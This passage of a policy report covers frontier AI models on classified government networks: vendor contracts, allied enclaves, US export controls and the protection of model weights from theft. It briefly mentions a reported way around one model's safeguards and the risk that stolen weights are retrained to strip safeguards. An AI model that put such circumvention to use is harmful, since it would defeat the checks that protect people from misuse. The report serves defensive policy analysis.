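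The eight companies play different roles and have ties to one another, so they offer fewer than eight independent sources of frontier models, perhaps half that number. Emil Michael described a mix of proprietary model developers, open-source suppliers and infrastructure companies "like Microsoft and AWS". Nvidia backs the startup Reflection, and Nvidia's chips are in many of the other companies' data centers. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

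Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon gave no prices or availability dates for the models, and a spokesperson said some companies were still finalizing their contracts. The announcement didn't name the models either. The 1.3 million users it cited were on the unclassified GenAI.mil, so that figure doesn't measure classified use. Two months later, the Office of Senator Warren objected in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

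Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages released through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted, on contracts from July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to warfighting, and these became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. Only one of the released contracts, OpenAI's, reflects a deployment on a classified network. The documents cover only three of the eight companies in the May announcement.

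Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start, about 1% of the ceiling, according to its notice of the award. The department may have spent much more since, but the ceiling doesn't show how much computing it has bought. The May agreements have no public ceiling.

### Which models are running?

A company may sign an agreement before its system is authorized, and the system may still have no users after authorization. Google's boxed system already had its IL6 authorization when Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* (2026) reported that Google was still negotiating to deploy Gemini in classified settings. The talks covered extra racks of GPUs and the first classified use of TPUs, the accelerators that Google designs.

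The table lists the models with some public evidence behind them, and how strong that evidence is.

| Level | Where | Models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Microsoft's Secret cloud | GPT-5.2 | Microsoft announced availability in January 2026 |
| Secret | AWS Secret-East | Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, Amazon Nova Lite | AWS announced availability in November 2025 |
| Secret | Google's air-gapped system | Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash | On the authorized list in April 2026; no version numbers |
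| Top Secret | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | GPT-5.2, after GPT-4o | Microsoft announced availability in January 2026 |
| Top Secret | AWS Top Secret cloud | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Launch announcement only |
| Classified, exact level not given | Palantir's Maven | Newer versions of ChatGPT; Grok | Michael described users' reactions in September 2026 |

The AWS entries come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) and *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Bedrock gives Amazon's customers access to models from several developers. The Claude entries are probably out of date for military users, since the Pentagon has been removing Anthropic's models. Without Claude, the only text-writing model those users would have from the Secret launch is Nova Lite, which is small and inexpensive. Amazon may well have added others since. Its unclassified GovCloud already offers models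 from OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and Meta.

The best evidence of actual use comes from Maven. Michael told reporters that people who had tried the models there liked the newer ChatGPT versions much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok "way faster than both of them", Vincent reports. This is good evidence that ChatGPT and Grok were running on Maven. It is weak evidence about which model is best, because Michael was defending a decision to drop Anthropic.

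The May agreements still seem to be the main public evidence for Nvidia's and Reflection's models. GenAI.mil hadn't reached the classified networks by the middle of the year. On June 30, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said only that the department was "looking at" higher classification levels for it (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

### Amazon's offers to contractors and spy agencies

Contractors also hold classified data, such as Secret drawings and test results for a new aircraft. Until recently, a contractor generally had to build and maintain its own classified computer system to work with that data. On June 30, 2026, AWS launched the Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets cleared contractors and research institutions do this work in Amazon's Secret-East region.

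Each customer gets its own isolated environment, which it reaches over a private connection from its existing secure facility. DISA has given the service a provisional IL6 authorization, and DCSA oversees it under the same rules as a contractor's own classified systems. Northrop Grumman was the first to use it. Amazon is offering up to $20 million in credits to help others move to it.

Amazon says setting up a new classified environment will take days instead of months. Those months are mostly spent buying hardware and fitting out a room, so a contractor that would otherwise have to do both will save time. But DCSA still has to approve the arrangement, and the contractor needs an accredited room where its staff can use the system. A company starting from nothing will therefore need more than a week before it can use a model on its Secret drawings.

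On the same day, Amazon made a larger offer to the 18 intelligence agencies. It will give them up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 if they move existing systems to its cloud. Amazon says this will help them escape "rigid vendor lock-in". The move would reduce their dependence on older suppliers, but it may make them more dependent on Amazon.

The full $1 billion, spread over a little more than four years, comes to about $13 million a year for each agency. It is a discount on Amazon's prices, so the agencies can't spend it elsewhere. Their $9 billion request for AI is a better indication of what they think they need.

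Amazon plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the government, with 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. At two kilowatts per accelerator, the rough figure used earlier for Paducah, that would power 650,000 accelerators. But the plan covers GovCloud as well as the Secret and Top Secret regions, and Amazon hasn't published the split. If a tenth of the capacity went to classified work, that share would power about 25 times as many accelerators as Venado has.

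NNSA, which oversees the weapons laboratories, has set up a cloud with AWS for Secret Restricted Data, according to another announcement that day. Amazon calls it the first cloud with an enterprise authorization for such data, and it will hold NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission. The Energy Department's own rules required a separate approval but evidently haven't kept the department out of the commercial cloud.

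### Data centers on military land

The armed forces also have land that data center developers want. A July 2025 executive order required the Pentagon to find suitable sites on its bases and lease them competitively. That October, the Air Force invited companies to bid for about 3,100 acres on five bases. The Army has also sought private developers for its bases.

Federal law lets a military service lease out land it doesn't currently need and accept payment in cash or in kind, such as new construction or utility services. The service keeps the land, while the company pays for the building and machines and finds the customers. Those customers may be ordinary businesses, as at the Energy Department's sites in Kentucky and Ohio.

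A base has some advantages over an ordinary industrial park as a site for an enclave. Its guards and outer fence count toward the protection of a SCIF, so the construction rules are less strict. A developer could set aside one building for secret work and connect it to the base's classified network. But a large commercial site needs a steady flow of construction workers, technicians and deliveries, which the base commander might reasonably prefer to keep out.

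For now, these leases mostly help get more data centers built. They could provide classified computing if the services negotiate reserved space before construction, because adding shielding and separate cabling later is expensive.

### What is scarcest?

The CIA and the NSA were short of chips in May 2026, but Constantin, writing about CoreWeave two months later, thought the constraint was "not chips but clearance". Both could be true, because an analyst with Secret documents can't use an accelerator in a commercial warehouse. The agencies lack accelerators in rooms that officials have approved and that can power and cool them.

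Cooling is a large part of the difficulty of installing AI hardware in secure rooms. One rack of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system holds 72 accelerators and draws roughly 120 kilowatts, many times as much as a rack of ordinary servers, so it needs pipes that carry liquid to the chips. An older secure room may lack both the pipes and the electrical supply. Workers then have to cut through the walls to install them, and the accrediting official has to inspect the room again.

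How much each shortage matters depends on the project's size. The 24 accelerators in the earlier estimate would need about 48 kilowatts. Many existing data halls could supply that, and a large developer could find the chips, so approval and staffing would probably take the longest. At the same power per accelerator, 50,000 accelerators would need 100 megawatts. That requires a major power connection and a new building, both of which take years.

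Cleared staff are also scarce, but a team that runs one data hall can run a second without doubling in size. The shortage is more serious for boxed systems, because every site needs someone who can repair the system, and for developers that promise to keep their own engineers involved. Specialists who can tune a model on thousands of accelerators and also hold a Top Secret clearance have many other job offers.

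Funding can also limit a project. CoreWeave already has accelerators and Leidos knows how to get a facility accredited, but their plan still depends on federal appropriations. Procurement seems to cause less of the delay than it used to, at least at the CIA. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said at Amazon's June event that the agency had cut acquisition times from 12–24 months to under six.

On this evidence, accredited space with enough power and liquid cooling is the scarcest of these in 2026. Agencies with funding can buy chips within months, but a new secure building takes a year or two even when nothing goes wrong. Chips would become the scarcer resource if agencies finished their buildings during a worldwide accelerator shortage and had to compete with commercial buyers.

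### Many vendors, and many places to defend

The Pentagon wants to use several vendors partly because of its experience with Anthropic. Michael also argues that the leading model changes every month or even every week. An agency with three models installed can switch when one falls behind, when its developer withdraws it, or when the agency and the developer have a contract dispute. The models also have different strengths. If Grok is faster and ChatGPT gives better answers, a watch officer may prefer Grok, while an analyst writing a long assessment may prefer ChatGPT.

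The objection is that every installation is another place to attack. Each has its own copy of the weights and its own administrators, and someone has to bring in updates. A spy service that wants a particular model needs to breach only one of the installations that hold it.

Suppose, for illustration, that one host runs a developer's model on three networks and each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy that year is about 3%. If a second host also installs the model on all three networks, there are six copies and the chance is nearly 6%. In reality the thefts aren't independent, because the hosts may buy the same chips and use the same software, so a single flaw could expose several copies at once.

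Adding a second model to the same host, by contrast, doesn't create more copies of the first. It brings in another company's software and support staff, but the building, guards and network stay the same. Most of Michael's argument is for having several models, which one cloud can provide. Amazon likewise says that GovCloud customers can change models without a new contract or security boundary.

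If every model ran in one company's region, a power failure or a dispute with that company could cut off all of them at once, and the Pentagon would have repeated with its cloud host the mistake it made with Anthropic. Two hosts at each classification level, each with several models, would avoid this without giving the weights to every contractor that asks for them. Boxed systems should then be for places that a cloud connection can't serve reliably, such as a ship at sea, and they could run smaller models whose theft would be less of a loss.

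## How do allied countries host such models, and who holds the keys?

Britain, Australia and NATO are buying classified computing from the same American companies that supply the Pentagon. Like the Pentagon, they have to trust these companies with their secrets, but they also have to accept that the companies answer to American courts and export officials.

An "allied enclave" can mean several things. A US company may build a classified cloud for an allied government. The United States may run its own enclave on an ally's territory, for instance at an air base. Or several countries may share one system through a body such as NATO.

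| | Ally's cloud, built by a US company | US enclave on allied soil | NATO system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose law | The ally's for the site and data; US law for the vendor and its exports | US security rules, within limits agreed with the host country | NATO security rules; local law around the site; US law for the vendor |
| Who administers it | The ally, the vendor's local staff, or both | US staff | A NATO agency, with the vendor's help |
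| Who holds the keys | The ally can; actual terms seldom public | The United States | The agency can; actual terms not public |
| Who can switch it off | The ally at once; the vendor or Washington by ending updates and support | The United States at once; the host country by withdrawing its consent | The agency at once; the vendor or Washington by ending updates and support |

Holding the encryption keys protects an ally's stored files but doesn't guarantee it new models or replacement servers. If an American supplier stopped deliveries, an air-gapped system would normally keep working at first, then gradually become outdated and break down. Some software could stop sooner, when its license expires.

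### Australia

Australia announced its Top Secret cloud in July 2024. AWS will build it for the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's counterpart to the NSA, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services*. It will serve the military and the country's 10 intelligence agencies. The Office of National Intelligence expects them to share material much faster as a result, according to its *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud*.

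Reuters' *Australia spy agency moves intelligence data to cloud in Amazon deal* (2024) reported that the data centers will be in Australia and that ASD's director at the time, Rachel Noble, expected to use more AI to analyze data there. The government calls the cloud "sovereign", but its announcement doesn't specify who will hold the keys or how much of the administration Amazon's staff will do, and it gives no opening date. ASD later signed a separate A$70 million contract with AWS while the Top Secret cloud was still in development. That contract is for public cloud services, according to iTnews' *ASD signs $70 million AWS cloud contract*, so it is little evidence of progress on the secret one.

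The Australian military has a second supplier, Google. On December 19, 2025, the Australian Department of Defence (2025) announced a multi-year "deed of standing offer" with the company for an air-gapped cloud. A standing offer sets the terms on which a customer may place orders, so signing one doesn't mean Google has delivered anything. The department promised that Australia would keep control of critical defense assets but declined to release other details.

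Having two suppliers gives Australia some protection if one fails or raises its prices. But both are American, so Australia has much less protection against a decision by the US government.

### Britain

Britain's Ministry of Defence awarded Google a £400 million contract in September 2025 for a system that uses Google's air-gapped product. Google Cloud (2025) promises that the data will stay on British territory under the ministry's direct control. *MOD awards Google Cloud £400 million cloud contract* (Horton, 2025) reports that Google will also hire a dedicated team in Britain to manage the technology.

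These two promises are compatible if the ministry holds the keys and approves everything the team does. But people who maintain a machine can often see more than its owner intends, so "direct control" depends on contract terms that the ministry hasn't published.

Britain's contract with Google Cloud is meant to modernize how it shares classified information with the United States, according to Government Transformation's *MOD strikes £400m Google Cloud deal to strengthen defence and data security*. Independence from the United States was never the main purpose, and using the same technology as the Americans is an advantage for sharing information with them.

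### NATO

NATO's communications agency, the NCIA, chose the same Google product for a training and analysis center in Bydgoszcz, Poland. The center, JATEC, studies the lessons of Russia's war against Ukraine. Google Cloud (2025) announced the "multi-million-dollar" contract on November 24, 2025, and expected to install the system for classified work over the following months.

Google promised to keep the data within "NATO's sovereign territory". NATO has no territory of its own, so the machines must be in a member country and depend on its power supply, police and courts. JATEC is a partnership with Ukraine, which isn't a NATO member, so someone must decide which NATO documents Ukrainian staff may see before they can ask a model about them.

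Allies don't agree on what a sovereign cloud is. Breaking Defense (2025) describes the usual version as located in the customer's country and often run by a local firm. But an expert quoted in *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025), from the British defense institute RUSI, said definitions vary enough across NATO to delay purchases and make systems harder to connect. A commander on Romania's defense staff said NATO was behind some of its members in adopting cloud technology (Hill, 2026, *Nato struggle to keep up with allies’ cloud adoption*).

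AWS removed one obstacle that September when it became the first cloud provider approved to handle sensitive data for every NATO member, according to Tucker (2026) in *NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America*. "Sensitive" isn't a classification level, so this doesn't show that AWS is allowed to hold NATO Secret documents.

NATO already uses frontier models heavily for cyber defense, but apparently not in an enclave. It has used up to 300 billion tokens a month from OpenAI's cybersecurity models, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). That is enough for three million conversations of 100,000 tokens, the length used in the earlier memory estimate. Fewer human questions could use that many tokens, because an agent may reread a large program repeatedly to answer one.

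Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help at a November 2026 exercise. NATO gets these models through Daybreak, an OpenAI program for vetted defenders. If Daybreak runs on OpenAI's own computers, as seems likely, OpenAI could end NATO's access within minutes.

### Other countries, and American bases

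Howays' *Britain Secures £400M Google Cloud Partnership for AI Defense Capabilities* (2025) mentions that German forces and Singapore had deployed Google's air-gapped technology before Britain did, but gives no details. There is little public evidence of frontier models on classified systems in Japan, Canada or the Gulf states.

US forces overseas mostly don't need the model weights stored nearby. An American officer in Germany can use the military's Secret network to reach a model in a US data center. A local enclave makes sense mainly where that connection might fail in a war. No public evidence shows a frontier model running in such an enclave, though the United States would have good reasons not to announce it.

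| System | Announced | Sum | Level | Frontier model publicly confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Top Secret cloud (AWS) | July 2024 | At least A$2 billion over ten years | Top Secret | No |
| British Ministry of Defence (Google) | September 2025 | £400 million | Classified; exact level not public | No |
| NATO's JATEC (Google) | November 2025 | "Multi-million" dollars | Classified; exact level not public | No |
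| Australian Department of Defence (Google) | December 2025 | Confidential | Not public | No |

Google's air-gapped product includes Gemini, as Breaking Defense noted in its report on the NATO contract, so Britain, NATO and Australia's military could already be running a frontier model. But a customer can buy the product for storage and ordinary software and leave Gemini out, or the customer's security officials may not have approved Gemini yet.

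### How Washington cut off two models in June 2026

Until 2026, the risk that the US government might suddenly cut allies off from an AI model was mostly hypothetical. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered every country and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

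Officials worried that a reported way around the models' safeguards could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A second letter, on June 26, exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covers the partners' foreign employees, according to the terms quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic described the partners as US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so allied governments weren't the first to regain access. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide, Fortune (2026) reported. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according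 to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Lawyers doubted that the order was legal in this form, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. The department has often sent private letters requiring licenses for particular exports, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown points out that remote use of cloud software did not count as an export under three earlier advisory opinions. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had it.

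The restrictions damaged trust regardless of who was right about the law. More than 100 American and allied cyber experts asked the government to lift them within a week, and some called them an own goal, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned Washington against "discriminatory" measures toward partners, AI Directory reported.

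Anthropic couldn't have turned off an air-gapped copy over the internet, but it would have needed a license to send an update. The order also covered transfers within a foreign country, so an ally's defense ministry might have needed American permission to give its copy to the country's own intelligence service.

### Agreements and markings

Before the United States sends classified information to another government, the two normally sign a security agreement. Each promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own, to use them only for the agreed purpose, and not to pass them to a third country without permission. The agreement doesn't oblige either side to share anything. American officials still decide case by case whether a release would benefit the United States and whether the recipient can protect the material.

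Markings on each document record some of these decisions. NOFORN means no foreign national may have the document. "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" means the United States may release it to Australia and Britain. Under ORCON, users must ask the agency that produced the information before sharing it further.

Under these markings, an answer can go only to countries allowed to receive every source it draws on. If it draws on one document releasable to Australia and Britain and another releasable only to Britain, it can go only to Britain. A single NOFORN source makes the whole answer NOFORN unless someone removes the material that came from it.

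American intelligence rules distinguish between disclosure, in which a foreign official sees information but doesn't keep a copy, and release, in which the official keeps one. Showing a foreign officer a model's answer on an American screen is disclosure, while giving a foreign government the model's weights releases everything in them. Officials may reasonably permit an ally to read the answers but refuse to hand over the weights.

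### Export controls on weights and chips

In January 2025, the United States created an export control specifically for model weights, through what the GAO, Congress's audit office, describes as a framework to control the global spread of advanced AI. The control covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Models with published weights were exempt.

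The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It formally removed the weights category on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

Removing the category simplifies the written rules for exporting weights but does not necessarily make exports more predictable. The old rule had a published threshold that an ally could check. The June order took effect through a private letter to one company, and the department could send another. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical criteria instead, which would let allies and developers anticipate a restriction.

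An ally also needs chips. The November rule restored license requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries, including one with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sent there would reach China. Australia, Britain and Poland are in neither set.

For the five added countries, the rule exempts sales to qualifying companies with US headquarters if the exporter reports them. An American cloud company in Singapore may therefore find it easier to get chips than Singapore's own defense ministry. This pushes a government that wants an enclave quickly toward renting from an American host.

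The rule could also affect a private company that hosts an allied enclave. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center, or a group of linked ones, will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. An ally that leases space from such a data center could have its chip order delayed because of the landlord's other customers, a risk that a separate facility would avoid.

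### Recognizing another country's approval

Each country accredits its own systems. According to AWS, Portugal has renewed its certification of AWS, which covers 66 services at the National Reservado level. That level is equivalent to NATO Restricted, the lowest of NATO's four classification levels. In Australia, an assessor certified by the Australian Signals Directorate has reviewed 167 AWS services for the PROTECTED level, which is below Secret, according to a separate AWS post.

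The Portuguese certification draws on SP 800-53, the NIST catalog that American officials also use. A vendor can therefore reuse much of its evidence, such as test results on how it controls passwords or logs access. The national official still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as the Navy's official had to after DISA's review. Britain needs its own approval to install a system for British secrets, even if the system already has American IL6 approval, and that British approval doesn't entitle Britain to hold American secrets.

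The British team that maintains Google's system may have British clearances, but the United States will want to know who they are once the system holds a secret American model. For some material, the United States may allow only its own citizens to work on the machine, which would defeat the purpose of a British-run system.

### An example: a secret American model for a joint operation

Suppose the US Navy has fine-tuned a closed commercial model on 9,000 Secret reports about sea mines. Australia wants to run the model in its own enclave during a joint operation to clear a strait.

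The Navy first checks the markings on the training data and finds that 8,800 reports are releasable to Australia and Britain, 150 to Britain alone, and 50 to no foreign country (NOFORN). Under the cautious rule for fine-tuned models, the weights take on the restrictions of all 9,000 reports, so the model is NOFORN. Removing the 50 NOFORN reports from the archive now wouldn't help, because the model may already have learned from them. Even if their owners agreed to release those 50, the 150 reports releasable only to Britain would still prevent the Navy from sharing the model with Australia.

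The Navy could ask the agencies that produced the 200 restricted reports to change the markings, but that could take longer than the operation. It could instead fine-tune the original commercial model again without those reports. They make up only about 2% of the training data, so the new version might be almost as useful, unless they describe the mines in the strait.

Once a releasable version is ready, foreign disclosure officials have to approve the transfer under the security agreement with Australia. Lawyers check the Commerce Department's export rules, which may restrict the commercial model, and the State Department's arms export rules, which can cover secret technical data about weapons. A 2024 exemption removes the license requirement for much of the defense trade among the United States, Britain and Australia, but it excludes a list of technologies. The developer must also agree,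 since its contract with the Navy might not allow anyone to host the model's weights abroad.

Australia's officials then have to accredit the model on their own system. Their American counterparts will probably ask who can copy the weights, who reads the logs, and how Australia will delete the model afterward. Australia can promise to delete it, but the United States would find it hard to confirm that no copy remains.

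Alternatively, the Navy could keep the model on American machines and give Australian officers a terminal. This avoids releasing the weights, but whoever manages the American logs could see the Australians' questions. The NOFORN version would still be unsafe to use, because any answer might contain something from the 50 reports, so the Navy would need either the releasable version or a person to review every answer.

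Retrieval may be the best choice if Australia already has a suitable commercial model in its enclave. The Navy sends the 8,800 releasable reports, and Australia adds them to its document library. Each report keeps its marking, and Australia can delete it later. But the model won't have learned the general skill of reading mine reports, so it may do worse on unusual ones. That is probably acceptable for an operation that starts in two weeks.

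### The argument for sovereignty

*Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian defense institute ICDS, argues that European allies must be able to use military AI, including advanced models, without the United States. They need such AI to coordinate operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Systems that depend on American cooperation could fail if the United States left Europe to fight alone.

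The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data is in another country. This creates a secrecy risk for allies that use a cloud the provider runs. The risk is much smaller for an air-gapped system where the ally holds the keys and its own staff run the machines, because the provider then has no readable data to hand over.

Vendors respond by offering local sites, local staff and separate management. Amazon has opened the first region of its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany. Three of the five new advisory board members it announced are Amazon employees. One of the two independent members is Philippe Lavigne, a retired general who held one of NATO's top commands. Local management should reduce casual interference from headquarters. But the advisory board can do little if a US order binds the parent company, and it can't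 provide a new American model if the US government refuses to export one.

Allied governments tend to answer that they gain something valuable by depending on the United States. Australia lists greater interoperability with American forces among the benefits of its Top Secret cloud, and Britain wants to exchange secrets faster. Both countries already rely on American intelligence and weapons, so an American cloud adds to an existing dependence.

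That answer is reasonable for information the United States already shares, but weaker for an ally's private assessments of American policy or for an operation the United States opposes. For that work, the ally needs at least one enclave it can run and repair for months without American help.

### Models developed at home

Mistral, a French company, develops its own models and publishes the weights of some. A European government can hold such a model under European law, fine-tune it on national secrets and keep using it whatever the US government decides. The French armed forces have taken this route. They have an agreement to use Mistral's models, and they have their own classified AI supercomputer.

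The usual objection to Mistral's models is that they trail the best American ones, but how much this matters depends on the job. For translating intercepts or sorting reports, a slightly weaker model that is always available may be the better choice. For finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software or one's own, a small gap in capability could decide who finds them first. That is why European institutions wanted Mythos even though they had alternatives.

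A European model doesn't make a European enclave independent, since it will probably run on Nvidia chips subject to US export rules. ICDS therefore calls for an entire European AI ecosystem, which would take many years and a lot of money to build. In the meantime, an ally could use an American frontier model for most work and keep a domestic or open-weight model installed as a fallback. It would have to use the fallback regularly to learn what that model gets wrong before depending on it.

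### What worries Washington

The United States has reasons to be reluctant to let allies host its models. Each allied enclave adds another copy that a hostile state could steal. An extra host at home would add the same risk, but American investigators can't freely search a foreign government's building. An ally could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, or lend it to a country that the United States distrusts. One legal basis for the June order was the risk that a model would reach Chinese or Russian military intelligence.

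Control over access also gives Washington leverage, and allies suspect that Washington values it partly for that reason. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reported that the United States decided which allies could use the most capable cyber models, and that at first only a few, including Britain, could even evaluate them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes this as treating access to frontier AI as a security matter, and presents the volatility of Washington politics as a problem for the AI developers too.

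Technical measures could ease the worry about theft. For example, a chip could prove which software it is running before it receives the key to the weights. But whoever controlled that key could stop the ally from using the model by refusing to renew it.

### Proposals for sharing

The most immediate proposal is to extend access to selected partners. After the controls eased, Anthropic and the US government continued with Project Glasswing, which gives chosen organizations access to Mythos for cyber defense. According to Axios, Anthropic had planned to add 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. This approach gives allies the benefits quickly without moving model weights abroad, but it leaves them exposed to another sudden order.

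Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies partner with companies to train frontier models at heavily protected facilities. They would start with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, and eventually fold other frontier projects into it. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and secure than one run by a single company or country, partly because soon only the richest states and companies will be able to afford the largest training runs.

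Belfield combines this with a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that met international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Registration and random audits would help inspectors trace where the chips went.

The partnership would give allies a share in the model, which a vendor's contract can't provide. But Washington would still lead it, and an administration willing to cut off allies overnight might not give them a binding vote. Companies would also have to hand over their most valuable work to a project supervised by several governments. Since June 2026, allies have had a stronger reason to want such an arrangement, but the United States has seemed less likely to agree to it.

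A smaller agreement could provide many of the same benefits. The United States could promise selected allies a notice period before it restricts a model they already use, and let them keep an approved copy in an air-gapped enclave during that time. In return, the allies would accept common security standards and American inspections of the machines that hold the weights. Six months' notice would give an ally's armed forces time to finish an operation and switch to another model, though it wouldn't make the ally independent.

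## What would stop a hostile state from stealing the weights?

Every laboratory, cloud company or ally that hosts a frontier model has a copy that a hostile state could try to steal. The approval rules for classified systems make this harder, but officials wrote them to protect secret documents. A stolen report reveals only its contents, while a spy service with stolen weights can run the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and look for weaknesses to use against the agencies that rely on it. If an agency has fine-tuned the model on secret data, the thief may also be able to extract some of that data.

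### What the rules for secret data miss

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that the most common security standards were not written with frontier models in mind. The review covered several commercial standards and SP 800-53, the NIST catalog on which most military approvals are based.

One gap is that ordinary network defenses inspect traffic crossing the data center's perimeter, while most traffic in an AI data center runs between accelerators inside it. A single modern chip can send close to a terabyte a second to its neighbors. Inspecting all of this traffic as it passes may be infeasible, and the links often have no place for an inspection device. An intruder who controls one server might therefore copy weights to another without crossing a guarded boundary.

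An attacker could also get in through a server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board. Administrators use it to restart the server or replace its firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) remotely, even when the operating system has crashed. Guo and Tomlinson list known flaws in these controllers that leak passwords or give an attacker full remote access. The controllers share a management network, so an attacker who takes over one may be able to reach the rest. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating that network as one of the most sensitive in the facility.

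The standards also barely cover checkpoints, which are complete, portable copies of the model. Software saves them regularly during a long training run so that work can resume after a crash.

The foundation studied single-owner data centers that train models, whereas most classified enclaves only run them. An enclave with 24 accelerators has far less internal traffic than a training center with tens of thousands, and it makes no checkpoints unless the agency fine-tunes. But it would still hold several copies of the weights. In the Navy example, they would be on the delivery drive, in internal storage, in the accelerators' memory and probably in a backup. The enclave's servers also have the same kind of management controllers as those training centers.

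NIST took its four zones for an AI data center (access, management, computing and storage) from SP 800-223, its 2024 security guidance for supercomputers. A companion document, SP 800-234, adapts the SP 800-53 controls to supercomputers. In the July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson describe what changes when these machines serve AI models. The access zone has much more to do, because a gateway there takes questions from many users and sends back text that could contain something valuable. They suggest logging the questions and answers, requiring a person to approve each new model before use, and, for some high-security centers, limiting how fast data can enter or leave.

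SP 800-239 analyzes threats and makes basic recommendations, with detailed guidelines still to come. Guo and Tomlinson count insiders and suppliers among the threats but leave both to the companion project. The draft doesn't by itself bind classified systems.

### What Congress has required

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. Section 1513 of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), explicitly covers model weights and lists theft, tampering, insiders and poisoned data among the risks. Companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon will have to follow the framework. The Pentagon will impose it through its contract rules and existing cybersecurity certification program, according to Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

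Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing the framework. It required only a progress update within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. Section 1512 called for a security policy for military AI within the same 180 days and a report by August 31, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

The law may change little for weights already in a classified enclave. The strictest tier of its framework must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", and a classified enclave is already such a system. The framework could therefore bring a contractor's unclassified servers closer to the enclave's standard without raising that standard. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

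A subcommittee draft of the next act, from the House Armed Services Committee, would add a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The House passed its version of the 2027 bill on July 22, 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), but the bill was not yet law in early December.

### RAND's five levels

How much protection a model needs depends on who is trying to steal it. RAND based its 2024 scale of security levels on this idea, after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and rated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each security level is meant to stop one class and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

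| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers only, guarded data centers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them | Two |
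| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, verified hardware | Eight |

A capable state may know of many software flaws that nobody else knows about, so defenders add more layers of security. A single flaw should then get an attacker through only one layer.

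The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Nevo, the study's lead author, has since proposed a two-to-three-year national program led from the White House, in a plan published by the think tank IFP.

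### The SL5 draft

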